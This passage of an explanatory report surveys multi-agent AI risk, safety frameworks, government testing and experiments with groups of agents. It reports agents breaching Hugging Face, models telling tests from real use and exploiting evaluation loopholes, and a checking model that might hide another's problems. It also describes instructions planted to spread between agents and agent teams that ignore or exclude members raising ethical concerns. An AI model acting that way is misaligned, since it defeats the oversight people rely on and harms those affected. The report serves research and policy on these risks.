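# Multi-agent risk in frontier safety frameworks and government AI testing

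## Multi-agent risk and how AI risk is assessed today

Multi-agent risk is risk that arises, becomes much harder to handle or changes in kind because several AI agents interact. An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools and observes the results in a loop, with little human direction. A coding agent, for example, reads a body of software, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. The developers of the most advanced models publish policies on the severe dangers they test for, and some governments have begun to require such policies by law. Government institutes also run their own tests. Nearly all of these developers and institutes test one model or one agent at a time.

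### Agents and systems of agents

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the loop to distinguish an agent from an ordinary prompt or a fixed workflow. In their account, an agent has a language model that plans, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a "scaffold" that adds tools and memory. Many instances of one design can run at once. Each instance has its own context and counts as a separate agent, even though they all share a model.

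A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. The agents can interact through messages, calls from one program to another, or files that they all read and write. For example, two employees' AI assistants that edit the same calendar form a small multi-agent system.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) does not count a risk as multi-agent if it could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. It sorts multi-agent failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should not, for example on prices in a market).

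Reid and colleagues give an everyday example of miscoordination. A contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate plain-text request that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with the values that are usually right, those for an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A tester who examined either agent alone might well pass it, because the chatbot's summary was accurate, the booking agent's defaults normally hold, and the fault lies in the handover between them. "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents," Tiberio Caetano, who co-wrote the report, told Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

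### Where agents meet

In the simplest setting, one organisation runs every agent. Coding tools already work like this when a lead agent starts several worker agents and gives each a part of the job. The organisation sets the goals and permissions, can keep all the logs and can shut down every agent. This is the most control anyone ever has over a group of agents, but it guarantees little. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI.

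Agents of different organisations can also interact on a marketplace or shared platform, where a contract or the platform's terms bind all participants. But each organisation governs only its own agents, sees only its own side of an exchange, and may want something different from the others.

On the open internet, strangers' agents interact without common rules. A consumer can run a personal agent such as OpenClaw, an open-source system for open-ended tasks, without asking any risk department for permission, and that agent can then use a company's website. A company that built its service for human customers can therefore become part of a multi-agent system without deciding to, alongside agents it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues base their three tiers of governance on the same division between one organisation, an agreed framework and the open internet.

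Multi-agent systems are less common inside ordinary firms than some accounts imply. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few of them connect agents on purpose. Customer-facing systems tend to hand a task over once, often with only one agent active at a time. The consultation covered companies such as insurers, marketplaces and banks, so it is poor evidence about what AI developers run internally.

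### Three kinds of assessment

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and shows that they share a line of reasoning.

The developer starts from a danger, say a biological weapon, and works out a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI model to that catastrophe. From that path it derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards apply. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to cause severe harm along such a path. Microsoft rates a model "high" on weapons if, among other things, it gives a person of medium skill meaningful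 help in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

The developer then tests the model, trying to draw out everything it can do, because a less thorough test could let a dangerous model pass. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer guards its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and limits what users can do with it. If those safeguards fall short, the developer holds back the release or stops development. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR read.

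METR also lists the dangers each policy covers. Weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research appear repeatedly, and some developers add manipulation, misalignment or loss of control. None of the twelve policies has a separate entry for interaction between agents, although a summary list can omit details from a policy's full text.

Legal duties follow the same pattern. Most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but providers of general-purpose models can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its signatories undertake to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of "model capabilities", with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They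 may add the model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics, which leaves room for measures of what a group of agents does. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The third kind of assessment comes from AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models or research their safety. UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute, describes a series of joint exercises by an international network of these institutes. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025. The third covered agents, which the participants defined as systems that use a base language model to reason, plan, call tools and carry out tasks. They said the testing of agents was at an early stage. Testing an agent means examining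 a model together with its tools, which is broader than testing the model alone. Adding a second agent that adapts to the first is a further step.

### Why the model became the unit

There were good reasons to start by assessing individual models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this practice to the assumption that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. The assumption held up well for years, as more computing power and data brought predictable gains. Training was also so expensive that only a handful of companies could build the most capable models. A regulator therefore had few firms to deal with, a definite object to test and an obvious time to test it, just before release.

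Testing groups of agents was easy to put off. Hammond and colleagues observed in early 2025 that advanced multi-agent systems were rare or ran in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, and that the safety of even a single agent was far from solved, which is still true. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers who cannot fully trust the results for one model have some reason to delay testing many together.

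Thresholds for multi-agent risk are also hard to set because they are derived from threat models, and Hammond and colleagues say that researchers are still working out the specific paths by which interacting agents could cause severe harm. Developers whose products will interact after release may also need to test them together, which means revealing information to competitors that they would rather keep secret.

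Goemans and colleagues think this arrangement is becoming inadequate. People who build on a released model can raise its abilities cheaply, including by combining many agents into a team, and its developer cannot foresee every way they might do this. Wide use can also produce collective effects that nobody could predict from the model. They argue that miscoordination, conflict and collusion do not appear when a tester evaluates a model in isolation.

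Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any team of agents can do. Several well-known examples, including Big Sleep, the Google DeepMind system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability, used models at or near the frontier. If that pattern holds, a careful test of the model catches much of the danger, and spreading effort over untried alternatives could mean that none of them is done well. Goemans and colleagues reply that they want to add to model-level tests, not replace them. The objection is strong for risks that depend on what agents can do, but much weaker for risks that depend on how many of them fail together, since making a model better does not by itself make its copies fail at different times.

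### A hundred agents

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 agents are at work and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* agents fail at once is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of 100. Summed over *k* from 10 to 100, this gives a chance of about 8 in 100 million that ten or more agents fail at once. If all the agents instead share one flaw and always fail together, that chance is 1 in 100, more than 100,000 times higher.

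| Source of the failures | Failure rate in a single-agent test | Average number of agents failing | Chance that ten or more fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1% | 1 | about 8 in 100 million |
| One tenth from a shared flaw, the rest independent | 1% | 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A shared flaw only | 1% | 1 | 1 in 100 |

A single-agent evaluation, meaning a test with no other adaptive AI agent present, gives the same score in every row. Repeating it a million times would only make the 1% estimate more precise. To tell the rows apart, a tester has to put many agents under the same conditions and count how many fail together. The middle row is perhaps the most worrying, since a flaw behind only a tenth of each agent's failures makes a mass failure thousands of times more likely than if the agents failed independently.

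The agents in the example do not affect one another, but the flaw they share is still a problem. Reid and colleagues point out that it has no real parallel in a workforce of employees who think independently. Interaction can make things worse, because an agent that receives a wrong answer from another may accept it and build on it.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which row is most realistic. The researchers had language models answer questions and compared their mistakes. Errors by copies of the same model correlated at about 0.68, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the copies err on exactly the same questions. Errors by different models correlated at about 0.40. The researchers convert a correlation ρ among *N* agents into an effective number of independent agents with the formula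 *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). Ten copies of one model are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from five copies to forty in a simulated betting market brought almost no improvement. The formula predicts this, because its result never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *N* grows.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation between models' errors to preference optimisation, a training step that steers a model towards answers that people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. But these models are small by current standards, and the questions all came from one set built around popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often models err together.

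Mixing models from different developers is the natural remedy, but it seems to help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

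Shared errors also affect testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it made the same mistake.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that all these numbers depend on what one takes independence to look like. Many models fail hard questions regardless of what they have in common, so the choice of questions, models and baseline changes how alike the models appear. Answering questions also differs from acting through tools for hours. These studies can't be used to calculate the chance that a hundred deployed agents will fail at once, but they do cast doubt on the habitual assumption in the first row of the table.

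### Five questions for every framework and regime

The same five questions apply to a developer's policy, a law and a government testing programme.

1. Do its authors name interaction between agents as a risk or as a source of risk? They might treat collusion as a danger in its own right, or treat a group of agents as another route to a danger already on the list, such as a cyberattack.

2. Do they attach a threshold or a required response to it? If they do not, a bad result obliges nobody to act.

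3. Do testers run several agents together? In a multi-agent evaluation, several agents interact and the tester measures the outcome for the whole group. Testing many agents one after another does not count.

4. Does anyone monitor interaction between agents in use, including inside the developer? Staff can put agents to work long before the public gets them, so a check timed for release may come too late. Monitoring is also harder than with one agent: Reid and colleagues describe records that lie scattered across many agents' contexts, and agents that act faster than people can review.

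5. Who is responsible when the agents belong to different organisations? Hammond and colleagues expect private firms, left to themselves, to do too little here, because many multi-agent risks are collective action problems. A firm that pays for a safeguard bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. One developer's policy binds only that developer, so for agents of several organisations the answer has to come from somewhere else: a law, a contract or the terms of a shared platform.

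## The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report and its proposals

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between people and AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025. Lewis Hammond, its research director, led a team of 44 authors. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at Meta, and none listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The project grew out of conversations in 2023 with members of the British government team that became UK AISI. Hammond and colleagues write that no author necessarily endorses every claim and that no employer endorses any of them.

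The report excludes risks that a single system could pose in much the same way. This rule depends on how a harm comes about, not on how many agents are involved. If a hundred agents each leak customer data by mishandling it in the same way, the problem is still a single-agent one, but it becomes a multi-agent problem if one agent persuades another to leak the data. The rule also excludes alignment, the problem of getting a system to act as its owner intends.

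Some cases are borderline. In one of the report's examples, a hacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job to a capable model with strict safeguards, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model with few safeguards. The two models need not interact. A developer could catch much of this with its existing misuse tests by letting testers use a second model.

### Three ways for a group to fail

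Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals match.

Miscoordination can happen even when every agent follows the rules it has learned. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind two self-driving cars. One has learned American rules and pulls over to the right, while the other has learned Indian rules and pulls over to the left, so together they block the road. The Foundation's team produced this failure with two language models. They expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating, except where agents have no time to communicate or don't realise they need to coordinate.

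In the report, conflict means any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for another, even if none of them is hostile. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. If every assistant did this, people would struggle to book a table while restaurants stood half empty.

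German petrol stations provide one example of collusion. Many began letting adaptive algorithms set their prices in 2017. A 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, which the report cites, found that this raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Such an algorithm can collude without being told to, because it can learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. The term "collusion" also covers agents with identical goals that work together against the wishes of the people in charge. For instance, a model that checks another model's work might hide problems it finds.

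Collusion matters to developers because many of their safety methods set one model to watch another. The researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers can prevent it fairly easily by restricting how models communicate and by varying their training and goals. In the Foundation's report, Hammond and colleagues cite Drexler but reply that hardly anyone has checked whether the safety methods withstand collusion.

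The hundred agents with one shared flaw, discussed earlier, don't fit any of the three categories. They fail at the same time, but not because they cooperate too little or too much. The report instead lists correlated failure as a risk factor, and acknowledges that some dangers come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with their goals. A policy that listed only miscoordination, conflict and collusion, terms that also appear in the EU's Code of Practice, would miss correlated failure.

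### Seven risk factors

The risk factors are conditions that make these failures more likely, largely regardless of the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues say that there may be more than these seven factors and that they overlap, so one incident can involve several.

*Information asymmetry* means that one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't. Suppose a seller's agent would accept anything above $40 for an item, and knows only that the buyer's limit is either $50 or $100, with equal odds. Asking $50 guarantees a profit of $10. Asking $100 earns $60 half the time, or $30 on average. So the agent asks for $100, and half the time it loses a sale that would have benefited both sides. A smarter agent would face the same problem, because a buyer with a limit of $100 has an incentive to claim it is $50.

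*Network effects* come from how agents are connected. A handover that preserves 94% of the facts in a document looks tolerable in a test, but eight such handovers in a row preserve only about 61%. Connections can also change suddenly, because a developer that updates one popular model may alter thousands of products built on it overnight.

*Selection pressures* act through training and the market. If a developer scores agents relative to one another, an agent gains as much from hurting a rival as from doing its own job better, so training may favour aggression or deceit. Users may favour similar traits when they keep the agent that bargains hardest.

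*Destabilising dynamics* arise when agents keep adapting to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. In a made-up example of how this can happen, one program always charges 99% of its rival's price and the other charges 127%. Each rule is sensible if the other seller's price stays fixed, but together they multiply the price by about 1.26 each full round, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 58 rounds.

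*Commitment and trust* can cause problems when agents can't make credible promises, because they miss out on deals that would help everyone. The ability to commit can also cause problems, because an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Others may believe the threat only if no human can cancel it, which gives the agent's owner a reason to remove human control. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was dead, followed this logic.

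*Emergent agency* means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, three programs could together design a dangerous chemical that none could design alone, if one plans research, another predicts how molecules behave and the third works out how to make them.

*Multi-agent security* covers attacks that exploit the number of agents or the connections between them. Many agents with limited access can each collect a harmless fragment of a secret, then combine the fragments. An attacker can also plant an instruction in one agent, which then passes it on to others.

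The evidence behind these factors is uneven. Simple algorithms have already disrupted prices and financial markets, so feedback loops and collusion are well-documented problems. By contrast, Hammond and colleagues described their discussion of emergent agency as quite speculative and knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They wrote in early 2025 that most of the risks in the report had not yet appeared. Developers can use the taxonomy to decide what to look for, but not to decide which of the seven factors deserves the most funding.

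### Is it enough to align each agent?

Hammond and colleagues use "aligned" narrowly, to mean that an agent acts according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. They argue that capable, aligned agents can bring about a disaster even if their goals are almost the same. This sounds exaggerated, because it isn't obvious how such a small difference in goals could cause an enormous loss.

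The traveller's dilemma, a game the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, shows how. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100 without seeing the other's choice. If the numbers match, each agent's owner receives that many dollars. If they differ, each owner receives the lower number in dollars, plus $2 for the owner whose agent named it and minus $2 for the other.

If both agents name 100, each owner gets $100. But an agent that expects the other to name 100 can get its owner $101 by naming 99. An agent that expects 99 does better with 98, and so on down to 2, where neither agent can gain by changing its number alone. Each owner then gets $2. If the ceiling were a million, the two owners' payments would still never differ by more than $4, but each owner would get almost a million dollars less than if both agents had named the ceiling.

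The unravelling occurs only if competent agents with slightly different interests also cannot bind themselves to an agreement, expect to be undercut, and care only about their own owners. Basu presented the game as a paradox because he doubted that sensible people would play it this way.

So competent agents with well-meaning owners would often avoid the harm. If each agent could commit to naming 100 on condition that the other did the same, neither would undercut the other. Agents that expected to deal with each other for years would have reason to protect their reputations. Modest concern for the other owner would also be enough. Moving from 100 to 99 gains an agent's owner $1 and costs the other owner $3, so an agent that valued the other owner's dollar at more than a third of its own owner's would have no reason to undercut an opponent it expected to name 100. Two copies of the same model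 might also both name 100 because each reasons that the other will choose as it does. The Foundation's team lists this kind of reasoning as a research direction, but the similarity that helps copies cooperate here could also help them collude where people want them to compete.

Private information is harder to overcome. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under standard assumptions, no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that a buyer and a seller with private valuations will make every worthwhile trade. Large numbers of agents are also an obstacle, since no assistant can negotiate with every other assistant that wants a table on Saturday. Miscoordination and correlated failure don't depend on selfishness, since the two cars that blocked the ambulance both had the goal of letting it through.

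Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system does good in general rather than only serving its owner. That would remove much of the conflict, but not the shared errors or incompatible conventions. Hammond and colleagues grant that better agents can do little for owners who are bitterly opposed, but they think such cases are fairly rare and that well-meaning people drift into conflict far more often.

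The argument shows that a group can fail even if every member would pass an alignment test. It gives no estimate of how often this will happen, and a developer can't derive a threshold from it.

### What the governance proposals would change

The Foundation's report makes seven governance proposals, most of them about a paragraph long. They vary considerably in how demanding they would be.

#### Research support

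Governments and private funders would have to provide grants, prizes, rewards for people who find dangerous behaviour, and shared software for experiments. Hammond and colleagues also suggest working with regulators in finance and cybersecurity, who have dealt with interacting automated systems for years.

Research could supply the threat models that developers need before they can set thresholds for groups of agents, though it would not change a safety framework directly. Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, names the Foundation's report as one of three papers that inspired a call for research proposals. Another is Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, which considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems before any single system reaches that level.

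#### Multi-agent evaluations

This proposal bears most directly on today's frameworks. Developers and AI safety institutes would have to run the tests. They could check whether agents can together get past safeguards that stop each one alone, whether agents keep cooperating after a malicious agent joins, and whether one agent can extract another's secrets. A framework could then set a threshold for what a group of agents can do, and a bad result could delay a release, as a single-model result can now.

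Hammond and colleagues name three obstacles. First, tests of single systems have known weaknesses that remain when more agents are added. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, a test may not measure what its designers think it does, and success in a test may not carry over to real use. Second, threat models are lacking. Without a threat model, a tester doesn't know how many agents to include, whose agents they should be or what they should be able to share. Third, commercial secrecy may keep rivals from testing their agents together. They suggest that governments could help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

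The report also mentions the expense of running many copies of a model and the difficulty of building a realistic but safe test environment. The number of combinations adds to the cost. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 trios, before a tester varies the models' tools or instructions.

These obstacles are serious for tests that involve more than one company, but they are a much weaker reason for a developer not to test a group of its own agents. The developer doesn't need a rival's consent, knows what permissions its agents have, and can draw a realistic scenario from its own internal use. All the agents in the Hugging Face breach belonged to one company.

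The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since recommended research and guidance on multi-agent interaction, which it said brings new risks as well as opportunities for defenders. It made the recommendation in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a submission to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but did not offer to organise joint tests.

#### Documentation of dependencies

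Developers already publish a "model card" that describes how they built a model and how it performs. Hammond and colleagues want similar records of the connections between systems. One existing design, the ecosystem graph, shows which products depend on which models and which models share data. Another, the reward report, tracks an agent that keeps learning after release.

Regulators would have to require or encourage such records, and both developers and the companies that build on their models would have to fill them in. A testing institute could then see that, say, a hospital's booking system and an insurer's claims system run on the same model, and test whether they fail at the same time. The records would show which systems might share a flaw but not how often those systems fail together, so the institute would still need to test them.

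#### Infrastructure for agents

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" predicts that agents will need shared infrastructure, much as the internet needed common protocols to work and more of them before online shopping was safe. Examples include agent IDs that let others recognise an agent and check its record, protocols for safer communication, and ways to undo an agent's actions.

They expect companies to build the parts that make agents more useful, such as communication protocols, and to neglect incident reporting and monitoring. Governments may have to pay for reporting and monitoring, and may also need to set minimum standards so that customers are not stuck with one supplier. The main change to a safety framework would be in monitoring after release, because a developer could trace an incident to particular agents and their owners.

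Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares agents to ships, which need navigation rules, tracking and ways to avoid collisions. An agent without an ID can be harder to spot than a ship with its tracker off, because the ship is still large, slow and visible, while the agent can look like any other traffic. IDs would work best if websites and platforms turned unidentified agents away, but they would lose some customers, and it would be harder to use an agent privately.

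#### Restrictions on development and deployment

Regulators could discourage training methods that reward deception among agents, or limit what groups of agents may do once deployed. Hammond and colleagues take several ideas from financial markets, where automatic circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far. For groups of agents in critical settings, they suggest staggering model updates, capping how many agents may interact, and forcing a pause when behaviour leaves set bounds. A framework that now sets conditions for withholding a model could also set conditions for stopping a group of agents, or limit how many may work together before a person reviews their actions.

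The restrictions are the least settled of the proposals. The report says it is still unclear what they should contain and where they are feasible. Developers of open models can't easily restrain them after release, and agents operate across borders faster than governments agree on rules. The financial precedents are also weaker than they appear. One passage says a larger minimum price step on a market should hinder collusion between algorithms, while another says a smaller step should, and both cite the same study.

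#### Liability

Courts and legislatures would have to decide who is liable when a single agent causes harm, and how to divide liability when several agents contribute to the same harm. Liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. Courts have decided few cases about what people should expect from AI agents. When several agents contribute, the existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help. It lets a victim recover the whole sum from any responsible party, and that party can then pursue the others for their shares.

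The legal scholar Kolt (2026) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to AI agents. He argues that its usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on them, because they make decisions that nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale that human agents never reach. He concludes that governing AI agents will take new technical and legal infrastructure.

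Clearer liability might push developers to test their agents together, because a court could ask why they hadn't. But it might also discourage such tests, because a company that has seen a bad result can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A legislature that wants more testing may therefore need to protect companies that test and act on what they find.

#### Societal resilience

The last proposal concerns developers the least. Hammond and colleagues point out that many institutions work only because people are few, slow or busy. Banks, for example, benefit from customers who rarely move their savings. If AI assistants moved everyone's money to the best rate every hour, a bank could lose its deposits overnight even if it had done nothing wrong.

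Governments and operators of critical services would have to find such hidden supports before agents remove them, and design systems that fail gradually. Developers' frameworks would change little, but a testing body would have to study the bank or the booking system as well as the model, to see how that system handles thousands of well-behaved agents arriving at once.

### The Foundation's work before and since

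Some of these proposals are older than the report. In September 2024, the Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, a post about a retreat that June, called for tests of several interacting agents, along with agent IDs and clearer liability. The Foundation was then working with Google DeepMind and several universities to organise a contest in Concordia, a simulated environment for studying how language model agents cooperate. It described the contest as one of its first steps towards evaluation standards.

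The Foundation's policy work has since become more practical. In early 2026 it held a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, bringing together 40 experts at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris. The resulting memo, described in the Foundation's *New Memo* in September 2026, sets out five areas for action: identifying agents, evaluating them together, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents early and rewarding responsible behaviour.

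Unlike the 2025 list, this one has a separate heading for incident reporting, which the earlier list gave as one example of useful infrastructure. It also adds insurance and government procurement to liability as ways to influence companies. It has no heading for restrictions on development, although its monitoring proposal includes automated containment that could respond as fast as the agents act.

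The 2025 report often did not specify who should do the work it proposed. Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government maps selected risks and controls to the parties that can act on them. The Foundation also held an online seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, on 10 September 2026. Its panel, which included specialists in standards and AI security, discussed which governments, companies and researchers should carry out each of the five actions.

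## Experiments with groups of agents

To show that interaction matters, a multi-agent evaluation must compare the group's result with what happens without that interaction. Since early 2025, researchers have tested groups of agents that write software, advise companies, order food and run vending machines. In several of these tests, a model that behaved well alone behaved worse in a group, but the effect was large for some models and absent for others.

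### How researchers build the tests

Researchers first choose whether to run every agent on the same model. If they do, a difference between the group and a lone agent can't come from a difference between models. Mixed groups are closer to an open market, but each agent's result depends on which others it meets. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest the Foundation helped organise in 2024. It attracted 197 people, and 25 teams entered final agents. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so contestants competed on what they built around it. The six best agents then played a tournament. Agents could often gain in the short term by refusing to cooperate, but this usually lowered both the group's welfare and their own results.

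A test of a group of agents needs an environment in which the group can lose something. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues in which agents share a lake, a pasture or the burden of limiting pollution. The resource collapses if they overuse it. The best of 15 models avoided collapse in only 54% of cases. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies the same idea to a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's need, but many withdrawals leave less for everyone later.

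Researchers also decide what the agents can communicate, and to whom. Agents may be able to send private messages, use a group chat, or only see the files that others leave behind. How the agents are connected can change the result. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a set of 900 tasks, includes networks in which several agents report to one. For three of the four models tested, information got lost at the agent receiving the reports in a way that did not occur in a simple chain.

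Experiments have to measure the group's result, such as how many patients a team's software misses or whether the lake survives. An average of the agents' individual scores would not reveal a faulty handover like the one that led to the wrong flight.

Finally, the researchers need a lone agent's result as a baseline. Suppose a team's software misses 40% of sick patients. If a lone agent's software also misses 40%, the interaction did no measurable harm. The comparison is fair only if the lone agent has the same task, tools and information, and a similar amount of computing power. Otherwise a group may seem more capable only because nine agents do more work than one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls for matched budgets, and for tests that remove one part of a group's structure at a time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study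 by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat groups at much lower cost.

Some failures, such as price fixing, require more than one agent, so testers can't use a single agent as a baseline. They can instead run the same agents without a way to communicate, or against competitors that follow a simple script. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, reports that bidders with a chat channel formed cartels without being instructed to. But the experiment had no scripted bidders, so it is hard to tell how far the cartels moved prices.

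### The Foundation's early experiments

The Foundation's ambulance example comes from a test by Hammond and colleagues that used two copies of GPT-3.5 as drivers. They trained one further on American rules for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules. GPT-4 Vision described each simulated road scene in words, and each driver then chose a move, such as changing lanes. A run failed if the two moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The drivers with extra training failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two copies of GPT-3.5 without it.

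Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. But unlike the baseline, the specialised drivers had both incompatible rules and extra training, and either could have caused the difference. Testing a pair trained on the same country's rules would have shown which one did. The rules are the more likely cause, because the drivers often disagreed about which side to pull over to. The Foundation's team describes the test as simple and says it may not reflect real vehicles, which rely on complex sensors and steer continuously.

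In another experiment, the team had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as a strictly factual style or one suited to teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers. Accuracy declined gradually as the rewrites accumulated.

The team presents this as evidence that chains of AI systems can spread falsehoods and bias. The questions tested facts, so the result supports the claim about falsehoods better than the one about bias. One model also did all the rewriting, and a single agent that revised its own text as often might have lost just as much. The experiment therefore doesn't show that passing work between agents makes the loss worse. Both experiments used GPT-3.5, which was already dated in early 2025, so their exact failure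 rates can't be applied to current agents.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a model keeps to the same standards in a team of agents as it does alone. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to lone agents and to teams. In ten of the tasks, which were based on US federal enforcement actions against companies, the agents acted as consultants writing a proposal for a client. One client was a regional bank that wanted to expand and raise its margins, goals that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents built software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

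The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. To make the baseline fairer, they gave the lone consultant the list of roles and had it simulate the team's discussions, and they gave the lone programmer extra rounds of work.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than lone agents for the client but worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from those that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and lone agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Some lone agents refused the job and received a perfect ethics score, which explains part of the gap, but without refusals it was still 2.27 points. People also rated 74 of the proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing which came from teams. The teams averaged 0.38 and the lone agents 0.72.

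The agents' messages suggest how this happened. A manager divided up the work, and an agent assigned only a financial projection did not consider who might get hurt. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and left those agents out of later emails. A team could therefore finish a proposal that some of its members had refused to work on. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied only on a language model.

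Team structure seemed to matter little, with only slight differences between hierarchies, flat groups and other structures across a sample of 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents. The choice of model mattered far more. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the newer model made lone agents and teams more cautious by the same amount. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

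*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that better models might solve much of the problem. The study covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each set-up. The basic team had a manager and eight programmers, who shared a folder of files but couldn't message one another.

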